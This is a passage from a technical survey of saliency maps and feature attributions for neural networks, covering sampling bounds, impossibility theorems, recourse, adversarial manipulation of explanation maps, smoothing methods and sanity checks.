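Running the model twice is enough to measure the effect of one particular change, but it is harder to find out whether any change within some range would have a large effect. The simplest approach is to draw random inputs from the range, run the model on each, and keep the highest output.

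To work out how many draws are enough, suppose that m features can each vary over a range of width w, and that an output within η of the true maximum is good enough. Let L be the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input, with the input's change measured by whichever feature moves furthest. Every point whose features all lie within η/L of the maximum is then good enough. These points form a box with sides of 2η/L, so a random draw lands in it with probability

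$$\left(\frac{2\eta}{Lw}\right)^m$$

For a chance α of missing the box altogether, the user needs about ln(1/α) divided by this probability.

In the researchers' example, ten features take about 20,000 evaluations. At the same settings, with α between 1% and 10%, the formula gives fewer than ten evaluations for a single feature and roughly 90 to 170 million for 20 features.

The multivariate formula in the appendix also gives too few draws when the maximum is at a corner of the permitted range. It assumes that the whole box around the maximum lies within that range, but at a corner only a fraction 1/2ᵐ of the box does, where m is the number of features. The maximum is always at a corner if the output rises with every feature. The guarantee then requires about twice as many draws for one feature, 1,024 times as many for ten (about 20 million), and about a million times as many for 20. Many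 functions fall off slowly enough around their maximum that fewer draws would be enough, but the guarantee also has to cover functions that don't.

The number of evaluations grows so quickly because the test covers every combination of changes. Testing each feature separately takes far fewer. For a 32 by 32 colour image, at the same settings and with a 5% chance of missing each maximum, it would take about 13 evaluations per value even in the corner case, or about 40,000 in total. It would not reveal effects that appear only when several pixels change together.

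L is seldom known for a deep network. Without it, a user can prove that a large effect exists by finding one, but can't conclude from a failed search that there is none.

### Does the worst case matter?

A defender of attributions can reply that almost any method fails if the models are allowed to be strange enough. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make a version of this point when they interpret the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues to mean that a large positive score need not indicate an important feature if the assumptions about the model are too general.

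The reply is fair, and the curvature bounds make it precise. If someone knows that a network is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, the opposite pair cannot occur and the score is informative. But they have to establish near-linearity separately, because the two networks in such a pair have identical scores. The worst case therefore matters more to a user who has only the attribution than to one who has also measured how the network behaves.

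Another response is to change what an attribution should measure. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and choose a score for each feature of each model. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range, so adding up their scores gives an attribution for the whole model. This attribution is always a weighted average or sum of the model's outputs, and choosing an attribution method means choosing the weights.

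In their example with two features between 0 and 1, the score of the first feature is

$$\int_0^1 f(x_1,y)\,dy$$

The first feature's score is the average output when x₁ is held fixed and the other feature varies over its whole range, which statisticians call partial dependence. This score is easy to understand, but it does not measure the effect of changing x₁. For a model that always outputs 1, both features score 1, although neither affects the output. For f = x₁(x₂ − ½), the first feature always scores 0, but when x₂ is 1, raising x₁ raises the output by half as much.

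The impossibility argument therefore still applies to this construction. Its scores are still linear, so adding a function whose relevant averages are all zero leaves them unchanged, and such a function can have any slope at x. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept that, in general, no choice of weights is best for all models, and they prefer to define evaluation measures for specific models. Their approach adds an explicit statement of which outputs went into a score.

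Their framework excludes the plain gradient. It requires two models with nearly equal outputs to have nearly equal scores, but the ripple example shows that the gradients of two such models can be very different.

Correlated features cause a different problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (one is a linear function of others). They show that the order of a collinear pair is effectively random. They checked the argument with 305 theorems in Lean, a computer proof checker, and propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble. Neighbouring pixels are rarely exactly collinear but often come close, which is another reason to give little weight to the ranking of individual pixels.

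### Attributions as advice on what to change

Some users, such as an applicant rejected by a scoring system, want to know what to change to get a different outcome, which is called recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method, complete or not, can in general both provide recourse and be robust.

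"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" assumes that the user can move at most a certain distance from the current input and needs a certain improvement in the output. The paper calls an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards an input that provides this improvement whenever there is one within that distance. It calls an attribution robust if it is continuous, so that it doesn't jump between neighbouring inputs. The paper proves that, for any reasonable way of measuring the improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

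The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose the user can move x by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving right achieves this if x is at least −0.75, and moving left achieves it if x is at most 0.75. To indicate a direction that works, the attribution must therefore be negative when x is below −0.75 and positive when it is above 0.75. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though both would work. The gradient, 2x, is zero at x = 0. SmoothGrad also equals 2x here, whatever the amount of noise, so averaging does not remove this zero.

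Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automatic check of profile pictures. The check measures the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. In one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero. Either darkening or lightening the background enough would have fixed the picture, but very small changes in either direction had almost no effect.

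The counterexample for Integrated Gradients depends more on how the user reads the scores. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the score at x = 2 is about −0.98. A user who wants to lower the output and takes the minus sign to mean that x should be lowered will raise the output instead. The score correctly reflects that the output is lower at 2 than at the baseline, but the user has mistaken this comparison for a direction in which to move x.

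As Fokkema and colleagues say, continuity is the property to give up if recourse is the goal. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest input with a satisfactory output, is always recourse sensitive. In a classification task without constraints, it is also continuous if the set of satisfactory inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but most deep networks probably do not. Where two satisfactory inputs are tied for nearest, the explanation can switch abruptly from one to the other. These points make up a negligible share of the input space, but many users may be close to one and could get very different advice than users with similar inputs. Fokkema and colleagues suggest presenting a set of options instead of a single direction.

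The reliable radius also explains when following the plain gradient works well. Suppose the user can move the input a distance of up to r and needs the output to rise by εr, and that some move within reach achieves this. By the error bound, no move within reach raises the output by more than r‖∇f(x)‖ + Kr²/2, while moving a distance r along the gradient raises it by at least r‖∇f(x)‖ − Kr²/2. Moving along the gradient therefore falls short of the required rise by at most Kr², which is no more than half of that rise if r is at most ε/(2K).

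For f(x) = x², K is 2. At x = 0, moving a distance r raises the output by r², an average rate of r, so the reliable radius for a rise of that size is r/4. The move is always four times this guaranteed radius, even though the function is smooth.

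## Stability tests and the effect of smoothing

The reliable radius depends on K, which is usually unknown for a trained network. Researchers can still test stability directly by slightly changing the input or retraining the network, then measuring how much the explanation changes.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for barely noticeable changes to a photograph that altered the saliency map but not the predicted class. They capped the change in each pixel value and took 300 small steps, each in a direction that increased the difference between the old map and the new one. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the highlighting towards a chosen region. After one such attack, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the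 map highlighted a cloud above it.

Each step of the search requires the derivative of the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, then tested the altered images on the original network.

They ran the attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had classified correctly. The attacks disrupted the ranking of pixels far more than random noise did, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three main methods to disrupt. But random noise matters more for everyday use because it requires no attacker. When they raised or lowered every pixel value at random by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the maps from before and after the change shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels.

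Two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000, so the maps still had much in common. The noise also left their overall shape largely intact. A saliency map may therefore reliably highlight the same part of a photograph even though its ranking of individual pixels is unstable.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability of gradient-based explanations to nonlinearity combined with high dimension. They consider a single unit g(w·x) and change every input slightly in the direction of its weight's sign. The relative change in the gradient then grows with the sum of the absolute weights, which is about √d for d weights of typical size 1/√d. However, a single unit's gradient is always a multiple of w, so this attack changes every entry by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels.

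It takes at least two units with different weights to change the ranking. The dimension argument still applies to such units, because an attack that can change more inputs can more easily switch one of them on or off. The maps for CIFAR-10 images were harder to disrupt than those for the larger ImageNet photographs, but the networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

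As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the attacked image, and the network responds differently to small changes at the two points. The explanation of one photograph therefore may not hold for a nearly identical one.

### Choosing the new map in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target. If e(x) is the explanation of image x and f(x) is the list of the network's outputs, they looked for an altered image x′ that minimised

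$$\|e(x')-e_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs from changing. The number γ sets the balance between the two.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested an attack on six explanation methods for the image classifier VGG-16, using 100 images for each method. The attack altered each image so that its explanation map resembled a target, usually the map of a different photograph. A picture of a dog, for example, could be given the explanation of a cat. In one demonstration, the map displayed text saying that it had been manipulated. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10. Someone who supplies an image and has the network's weights can therefore largely decide what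 an auditor will see in a saliency map.

Their explanation is geometric. Since the output barely changes, the altered image lies almost on the same surface of constant output as the original. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. The surfaces of a ReLU network have corners. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

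At (0.01, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). At (−0.01, 1), only 0.022 away, the output is still 1 but the gradient is (0, 1). Judged by the gradient, x₁ matters as much as x₂ at the first point and doesn't matter at the second.

Softplus rounds off the corners:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Softplus with parameter β is never more than 0.69/β above ReLU, and its second derivative is at most β/4. Increasing β therefore brings it closer to ReLU but makes it bend more sharply near zero. With β = 10 in the example, the first entry of the gradient changes only from 0.52 to 0.48 between the two points.

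Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version for networks with softplus units. For two nearby inputs p and q with the same output,

$$\left\|\frac{\nabla f(p)}{\|\nabla f(p)\|}-\frac{\nabla f(q)}{\|\nabla f(q)\|}\right\|\le \beta\,C\,s(p,q)$$

Here s(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. Each gradient is divided by its length, so the bound concerns only its direction. The proof requires that the gradient not become too short.

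The factor β comes from the chain rule. Every term in a layered network's second derivative contains exactly one second derivative of an activation function, which for softplus is at most β/4. The other factors are weights and first derivatives of activation functions, and the first derivative of softplus never exceeds 1.

The bound guarantees stability when βC is small, but a large βC does not prove that a map is unstable. The distance s(p, q) can also be much larger than the straight-line distance between the two images, so images that look identical may be far apart by this measure.

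### Maps from different training runs

Retraining a network from different random starting weights can also change its saliency maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found distinct maps for networks with different initialisations, as Ye and Farnia (2024) report in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*. Woerl and colleagues proposed averaging over many trained networks, which removes this noise but multiplies the computation needed for training.

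Ye and Farnia compared the maps of pairs of trained networks on ImageNet photographs. The networks in the table's first pair were trained on separate sets of 500,000 images. Overlap is the number of pixels in both networks' top 500 divided by the number in at least one network's top 500. Structural similarity measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical ones. SmoothGrad used 100 noisy copies of each image and a noise level σ of 15% of the pixel range.

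| Networks compared | Overlap, gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad | Similarity, gradient | Similarity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training images | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.227 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training recipes | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.140 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

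An overlap of 0.061 means that the two networks agreed on about 57 of their top 500 pixels. SmoothGrad raised this to about 109, a real gain in stability, but most of the top pixels still differed. The coarse heatmaps of Grad-CAM looked far more alike, with a similarity of 0.872 for the first pair, yet their overlap was only 0.110. So a visual resemblance between two networks' maps is weak evidence that their highest-ranked pixels agree.

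Whether this variation is a problem depends on how researchers use the maps. Each map describes its own network, so someone debugging one network does not need other networks' maps to match. But a researcher who uses saliency maps to discover, for example, which part of a retinal photograph reveals anaemia wants to learn about eyes, so a result that changes with the training run does not answer the question.

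Adding noise to the input cannot remove every difference between training runs. For example, if a feature is always zero in the training data, a linear model's weight for that feature keeps its random starting value. The gradient with respect to the feature equals that weight at every noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad returns the same random value. Averaging the gradients of networks with different starting weights would bring the value close to zero.

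### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad works well against rapid fluctuations. The rippled function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has the derivative 1 + 10 cos(1000x), while the slope that matters for practical changes is 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=1+10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$$

With σ = 0.002, the ripple in the derivative falls from 10 to about 1.35. With σ = 0.005 it falls to 0.00004, and SmoothGrad gives the slope of the underlying line.

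These figures assume an unlimited number of noisy copies. With σ = 0.005, the derivative at a single copy can still be anywhere between −9 and 11, with a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging the 50 copies that Smilkov and colleagues recommend leaves an error of about 1, which is as large as the slope, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 copies. Just two model outputs, at x and x + 0.5, give the slope of the underlying line to within 4%.

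Averaging also limits how fast an explanation can vary, even for a network with kinks. Compare SmoothGrad at two nearby inputs, x and y. Their noisy copies come from two overlapping bell curves. Copies from the overlap contribute equally to both averages, and the share outside it is at most 0.40‖x − y‖/σ. No gradient is longer than L, so outside the overlap the two sets of gradients differ by at most 2L on average. Therefore

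$$\|\mathrm{SG}(x)-\mathrm{SG}(y)\|\le 0.80\,\frac{L}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|$$

Doubling the noise halves the bound, whatever the input dimension. Agarwal and colleagues proved a result with the same scaling but printed the constant as ½, which is too small. For example, f(x) = |x| has L = 1, and its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. SmoothGrad rises through zero with a slope of 0.80/σ, which exceeds the 0.5/σ that their constant would allow.

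The bound can be very loose. For the rippled function with σ = 0.005, it allows SmoothGrad to vary at a rate of up to about 1,760, but the true maximum is about 0.04. The bound also holds only in the limit of many noisy copies. With a finite number, the map varies even when the image does not if a user draws new noise each time. A larger σ means more copies are needed to average out this sampling error. In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that smaller values of σ gave robust explanations with fewer copies.

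### Smoothing the network itself

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a remedy called β-smoothing, which keeps the trained weights but replaces every ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation. This takes only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs a backward pass for each noisy copy. They recommend a β of around 1.

For a single unit, the researchers proved that β-smoothing is equivalent to averaging the gradient over random noise with a bell-shaped distribution close to the Gaussian. In the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), β-smoothing with β = 1 changes the gradient at (3, 1) from (1, −1) to (0.73, −0.73), while SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives (0.76, −0.76). The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where they only observed that the two methods' maps look similar.

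Lowering β on manipulated images restored the original explanation. Even under direct attacks by an informed attacker, β-smoothing and SmoothGrad were both much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed methods, though not immune. Smoothing therefore makes explanations more stable, but the smoothed network is not the one in use. With β = 1, a unit whose summed input is zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such differences accumulate from layer to layer. A user should at least check that the smoothed network still predicts the same class as the original.

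Someone who controls the training can make the network itself smoother by adding a curvature penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the change in the gradient between a training image and a slightly altered copy. Comparing two separate points captures the gradient's jumps at the kinks of a ReLU network, which the network's second derivative misses. Such a penalty may reduce accuracy only slightly. For example, removing the ripple from x + 0.01 sin(1000x) changes the output by at most 0.01 but lowers K from 10,000 to zero.

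But training can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the network's logits, which lowers K without increasing the distance over which the gradient stays accurate. Penalising normalised curvature, which is measured relative to the size of the gradient, avoids this. Neither penalty guarantees low curvature at images unlike those in the training set.

### What smoothing gives up

A smoothed explanation describes a smoothed version of the model. For the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (3, 1), the gradient correctly predicts that the output falls by 0.5 when x₁ falls by 0.5, but when x₁ falls by 2, it predicts a fall of 2 and the actual fall is 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 predicts falls of 0.38 and 1.52, which is less accurate for the small change and more accurate for the large one.

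Ye and Farnia measure how far smoothing moves the map from the original, a distance they call the fidelity error. Their upper bound on this error is proportional to σ√d, because a noisy copy lies about σ√d from the image and its gradient can therefore differ from the image's gradient by about Kσ√d.

Their bound on instability, by contrast, does not depend on dimension. It applies to two training sets that differ in a single example, and it falls as the noise increases. The theorem gives this improvement as a factor of 1/σ raised to a power below 1, although their introduction describes it as a factor of 1/σ. If the power is ½, halving the bound takes four times as much noise. Increasing the number of inputs from 3,072 to 150,528, as in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, therefore multiplies the possible loss of fidelity by 7 without changing the guaranteed gain in stability.

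With σ at 15% of the pixel range, the noisy copies of the larger image lie about 58 units from the original, compared with 388 units between an all-black and an all-white image. The smoothed gradient can still be close to the gradient at the original input. For f(x) = x², the gradients on either side of the input average to the derivative at the input, so SmoothGrad gives the exact derivative however much noise the user adds.

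In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance between two networks' maps fell steadily as σ increased, and the distance from the unsmoothed map rose. The fall somewhat overstates the improvement in agreement, because averaging also reduces the maps' magnitude. Halving every value in both maps would halve the distance between them without making them agree any more. The overlap of the top 500 pixels is not affected by this scaling, and it roughly doubled for most pairs.

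Ye and Farnia's fidelity differs from local fidelity because it measures how close an explanation is to the unsmoothed gradient. The unsmoothed gradient is therefore perfect by definition, even where its predictions fail. For the rippled function at x = 0, the derivative is 11 and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.005 gives 1, so the fidelity error is 10. Yet SmoothGrad predicts the effect of a step of 0.5 far better than the derivative does. A large distance from the gradient matters only to someone who needs to know the effect of input changes smaller than the noise.

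Mehrpanah and colleagues define a similar quantity, the explanation gap. It is the squared distance between the gradients of the original model and those of the smoothed model that an explanation implicitly describes, summed over the data. Since they usually cannot compute the smoothed model, they estimate the gap as the difference in average spatial frequency between the raw gradient map and the explanation. Grainier maps have a higher average frequency.

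For a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the raw gradient had a frequency of 0.390 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Training the same architecture with softplus units (β = 0.9) instead of ReLU gave a raw gradient with a frequency of 0.202, which is smoother than the SmoothGrad result on the ReLU network. The gap between the raw gradient and SmoothGrad was only 0.005 on the softplus network, and 0.001 on ViT-B16, a vision transformer.

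Training with softplus thus gives smoother maps without a separate smoothing step. The gain is mainly in appearance, since the researchers measured grain and did not test whether the maps predict the effect of changing pixels. The gap for a raw gradient is always zero, so a gap of zero for the softplus network does not indicate how useful its gradient is. The estimate also does not depend on where the highlighting falls. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that a map shifted to the wrong part of the image would show no gap.

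### Adversarial training with smoother features

Adversarial training, which removed the effect of dimension in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, can also make explanations more stable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones and with a third kind that also smooths its internal features. Near the start of this third kind of network, a small block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the original features, so later layers receive a smoother signal along with the fine detail.

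They scored the maps in several ways. The Gini index measures how strongly a map concentrates on a few pixels. Relative output stability compares the relative change in a map with the change in the logits, so lower is better. ROAD tests faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much accuracy falls, so higher is better. The table gives their results for the raw gradient on CIFAR-10.

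| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROAD score | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

When the researchers added noise to an image without changing the prediction, the explanation maps changed less in networks with adversarial training, and less still when feature smoothing was added. The improvement was clearest on Imagenette. However, this stability came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, which on Imagenette fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training alone and to 66.6% with both methods.

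Relative output stability got worse under adversarial training on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. Part of this worsening may come from the measure itself, which divides by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is meant to make that change smaller, which raises the score even if the maps vary no more than before.

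On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the raw gradient's score (lower is better) rose from 11.03 with ordinary training to 13.12 with adversarial training, and feature smoothing lowered it to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, smoothing helped negligibly. The raw gradients of the Gaussian-smoothed networks never scored as well as those of the ordinary networks, although a median filter did better than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the smoothed network's score as 4.36 in one place and 4.16 in another, and only the second is better than the ordinary network's 4.25.

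The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. With the raw gradient, the smoothed networks had slightly higher ROAD scores than the ordinary networks on two datasets and a clearly higher score on Imagenette, at 0.19 against 0.13. With Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the smoothed network scored lower, at 0.28 against 0.32. These scores also come from different networks, and a network that easily loses much of its accuracy when pixels are removed can score well with a mediocre map.

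The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps on a scale of 1 to 5. Ratings for trust in the model's classification averaged 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08, 2.99 and 3.33, respectively. The participants could judge only appearance, because they were not shown what the network would do if the highlighted pixels changed. They placed more trust in the robust networks, which were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images from both datasets in the study.

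### Stability scores that favour uniform maps

A method that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable but does not show which pixels matter. Stability scores can therefore favor uninformative methods, as a recent variant of Integrated Gradients illustrates.

Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients, the method of Myana and colleagues, moves along the same path from the baseline to the input. At each step it takes the change in the output and divides it among the inputs. If gᵢ is the derivative with respect to input i, that input's share is

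$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the change across inputs. A small τ assigns nearly all of the change to the inputs with the largest derivatives, while a very large τ gives every input the same share. The researchers chose τ = 3 after experiments.

In the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), the output changes only on the second half of the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), where the gradient is (1, −1). Both derivatives have a square of 1, so the new method gives each input a score of 0.5, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5. The new method's scores don't show that raising x₂ lowers the output. If we add a third input that the network ignores, the new method with τ = 3 gives it a score of 0.26 and the other two 0.37 each, whereas Integrated Gradients correctly gives it zero.

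The shares can be even closer to equal for an image. Where the gradient has a length of 1, no pixel can get more than 1.4 times the share of another. Myana and colleagues report that the weights concentrate on fewer pixels where the output changes quickly along the path, so their maps are not uniform. But the formula still spreads credit widely wherever the gradient is small.

The stability test added 50 random perturbations to each of 100 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1. One score was the largest distance between the maps before and after perturbation. On the classifier ResNet101, it fell from 0.687 for Integrated Gradients to 0.000086, a factor of about 8,000. Much of this drop is due to the scale of the maps. A map that spreads a total score of 1 evenly over 150,528 values has a length of only 0.0026, so the distance between two such maps is bound to be small.

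A relative measure corrects for scale. If e(x) is the explanation, relative input stability is

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\|e(x')-e(x)\|\,/\,\|e(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|\,/\,\|x\|}$$

A value of 1 means that a 1% change in the input changes the map by at most 1%. On the same network, this score fell from 30.3 to 1.07. This 28-fold gain in stability is still large, but far smaller than 8,000-fold. The relative measure also does not correct for uniformity. If every pixel gets an equal share of the output, the map changes only as much, in relative terms, as the output does.

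Myana and colleagues used three faithfulness tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores. On average, their method beat the strongest competitor by only 0.44%. These tests depend only on the ranking of the pixels, and a nearly uniform map can preserve that ranking through tiny differences between scores.

Maps from their method did overlap more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, by about 28% on average compared with the next best method. On ResNet101, the average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.16, against 0.08 for Integrated Gradients. Marking the whole image would score higher than both, because the objects appear to fill over a third of the average photograph. The test also measures only whether a map covers the object, not whether the network relies on the object.

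The same experiments tested SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 copies, and its scores depended heavily on the measure. Its explanations overlapped with the objects better than those of Integrated Gradients on all six ImageNet classifiers and changed less in absolute terms under perturbation. But on ResNet101 its relative stability was worse, at 102 against 30 for Integrated Gradients. It also came last on all six networks in the insertion test, which restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values and SmoothGrad does not, so smoothing may not be the only cause of these differences.

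Stability scores can also hardly change when a network loses what it learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the output, rose sharply from the second or third layer onwards. Maximum sensitivity, the stability score that Myana and colleagues reduced 8,000-fold, hardly changed.

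## Tests in which the right answer is known

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes, but not whether it should have changed. Judging that requires knowing in advance what a good explanation would show. One approach is to destroy what a network has learned and check whether its explanations change. Another is to design images in which only certain pixels can reveal the class, then check whether the explanation marks those pixels.

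### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared the maps of trained networks with those of networks that had learned nothing useful. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look the same as those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps contain no information about how images relate to labels.

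The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps changed when the labels were shuffled, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the pixel rankings took the sign of the scores into account. On an ImageNet photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the ranking included the signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

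Multiplying by the input explains this. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black (value 0) and the rest are white (value 1). If we multiply this image by two unrelated random gradients, every black pixel scores zero both times. The two rankings of the pixels by absolute score then have a correlation of 0.98, while the rankings by signed score have a correlation of about zero.

Even an untrained network can produce a map that traces the outline of an object. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that scans an image with one 3-by-3 filter, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's derivative depends only on which of the nine ReLUs covering it are on. In a uniform area they are either all on or all off, so every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map. An edge detector, which uses no network, gives pictures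 strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

### What the criticisms leave standing

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps for a trained network and a random one can both be correct. If a picture contains a single centred object, a random network may respond mostly to it because there is little else in the picture, and a trained network should respond to it too.

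They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from a random network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they paired small ImageNet photographs so that only one photograph in each pair determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

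Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, which show that guided backpropagation can depend on training but not how reliably it does. The 2018 result still matters for ordinary photographs of a single object, where it may be impossible to tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network was trained. The outcome may also vary with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects and reports that explanations of one such network, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

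Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the weight test cannot rank the methods that pass it. Researchers often compare the old and new maps by structural similarity. For two maps A and B with equal averages, and leaving out some small constants, this is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Random noise has zero covariance with any other map, so a method that returned pure noise would score very well. The test therefore favours the plain gradient, whose maps are noisy.

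Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. A pixel that doesn't affect the lower layers' output cannot affect the final output, whatever weights the upper layers have. Strongly active units tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and every unit in one group is ten times as active as every unit in the other. If the active group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the other group contributes more is only about 3%. Networks with skip connections change even less. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with the originals.

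The same study also tested faithfulness on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies and measuring how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This result doesn't fully restore confidence in guided backpropagation, because blurring the main object would lower the probability for almost any good classifier. A method that finds objects from their edges could therefore do well without describing the particular network.

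Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only as a pass-or-fail check. Neither they nor Yona and Greenfeld dispute its premise that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if the map would be the same whatever the network had learned.

### A shift that the network cancels out

Sometimes an explanation ought to stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant list of numbers m to every input and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If a unit has weights w and constant b, changing b to b − w·m gives

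$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

Every unit then has the same value as before, so the outputs and gradients do not change. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should not change either, and they call this requirement input invariance.

The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) outputs 1 at (3, 1). If we add 2 to the first input and adjust the bias to compensate, the network becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 3), which still outputs 1 at the shifted point (5, 1). The gradient is still (1, −1), but gradient times input changes from (3, −1) to (5, −1), and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) changes from (1.5, −0.5) to (1.25, −0.25). Moving the baseline to (2, 0) along with the data restores the original Integrated Gradients scores.

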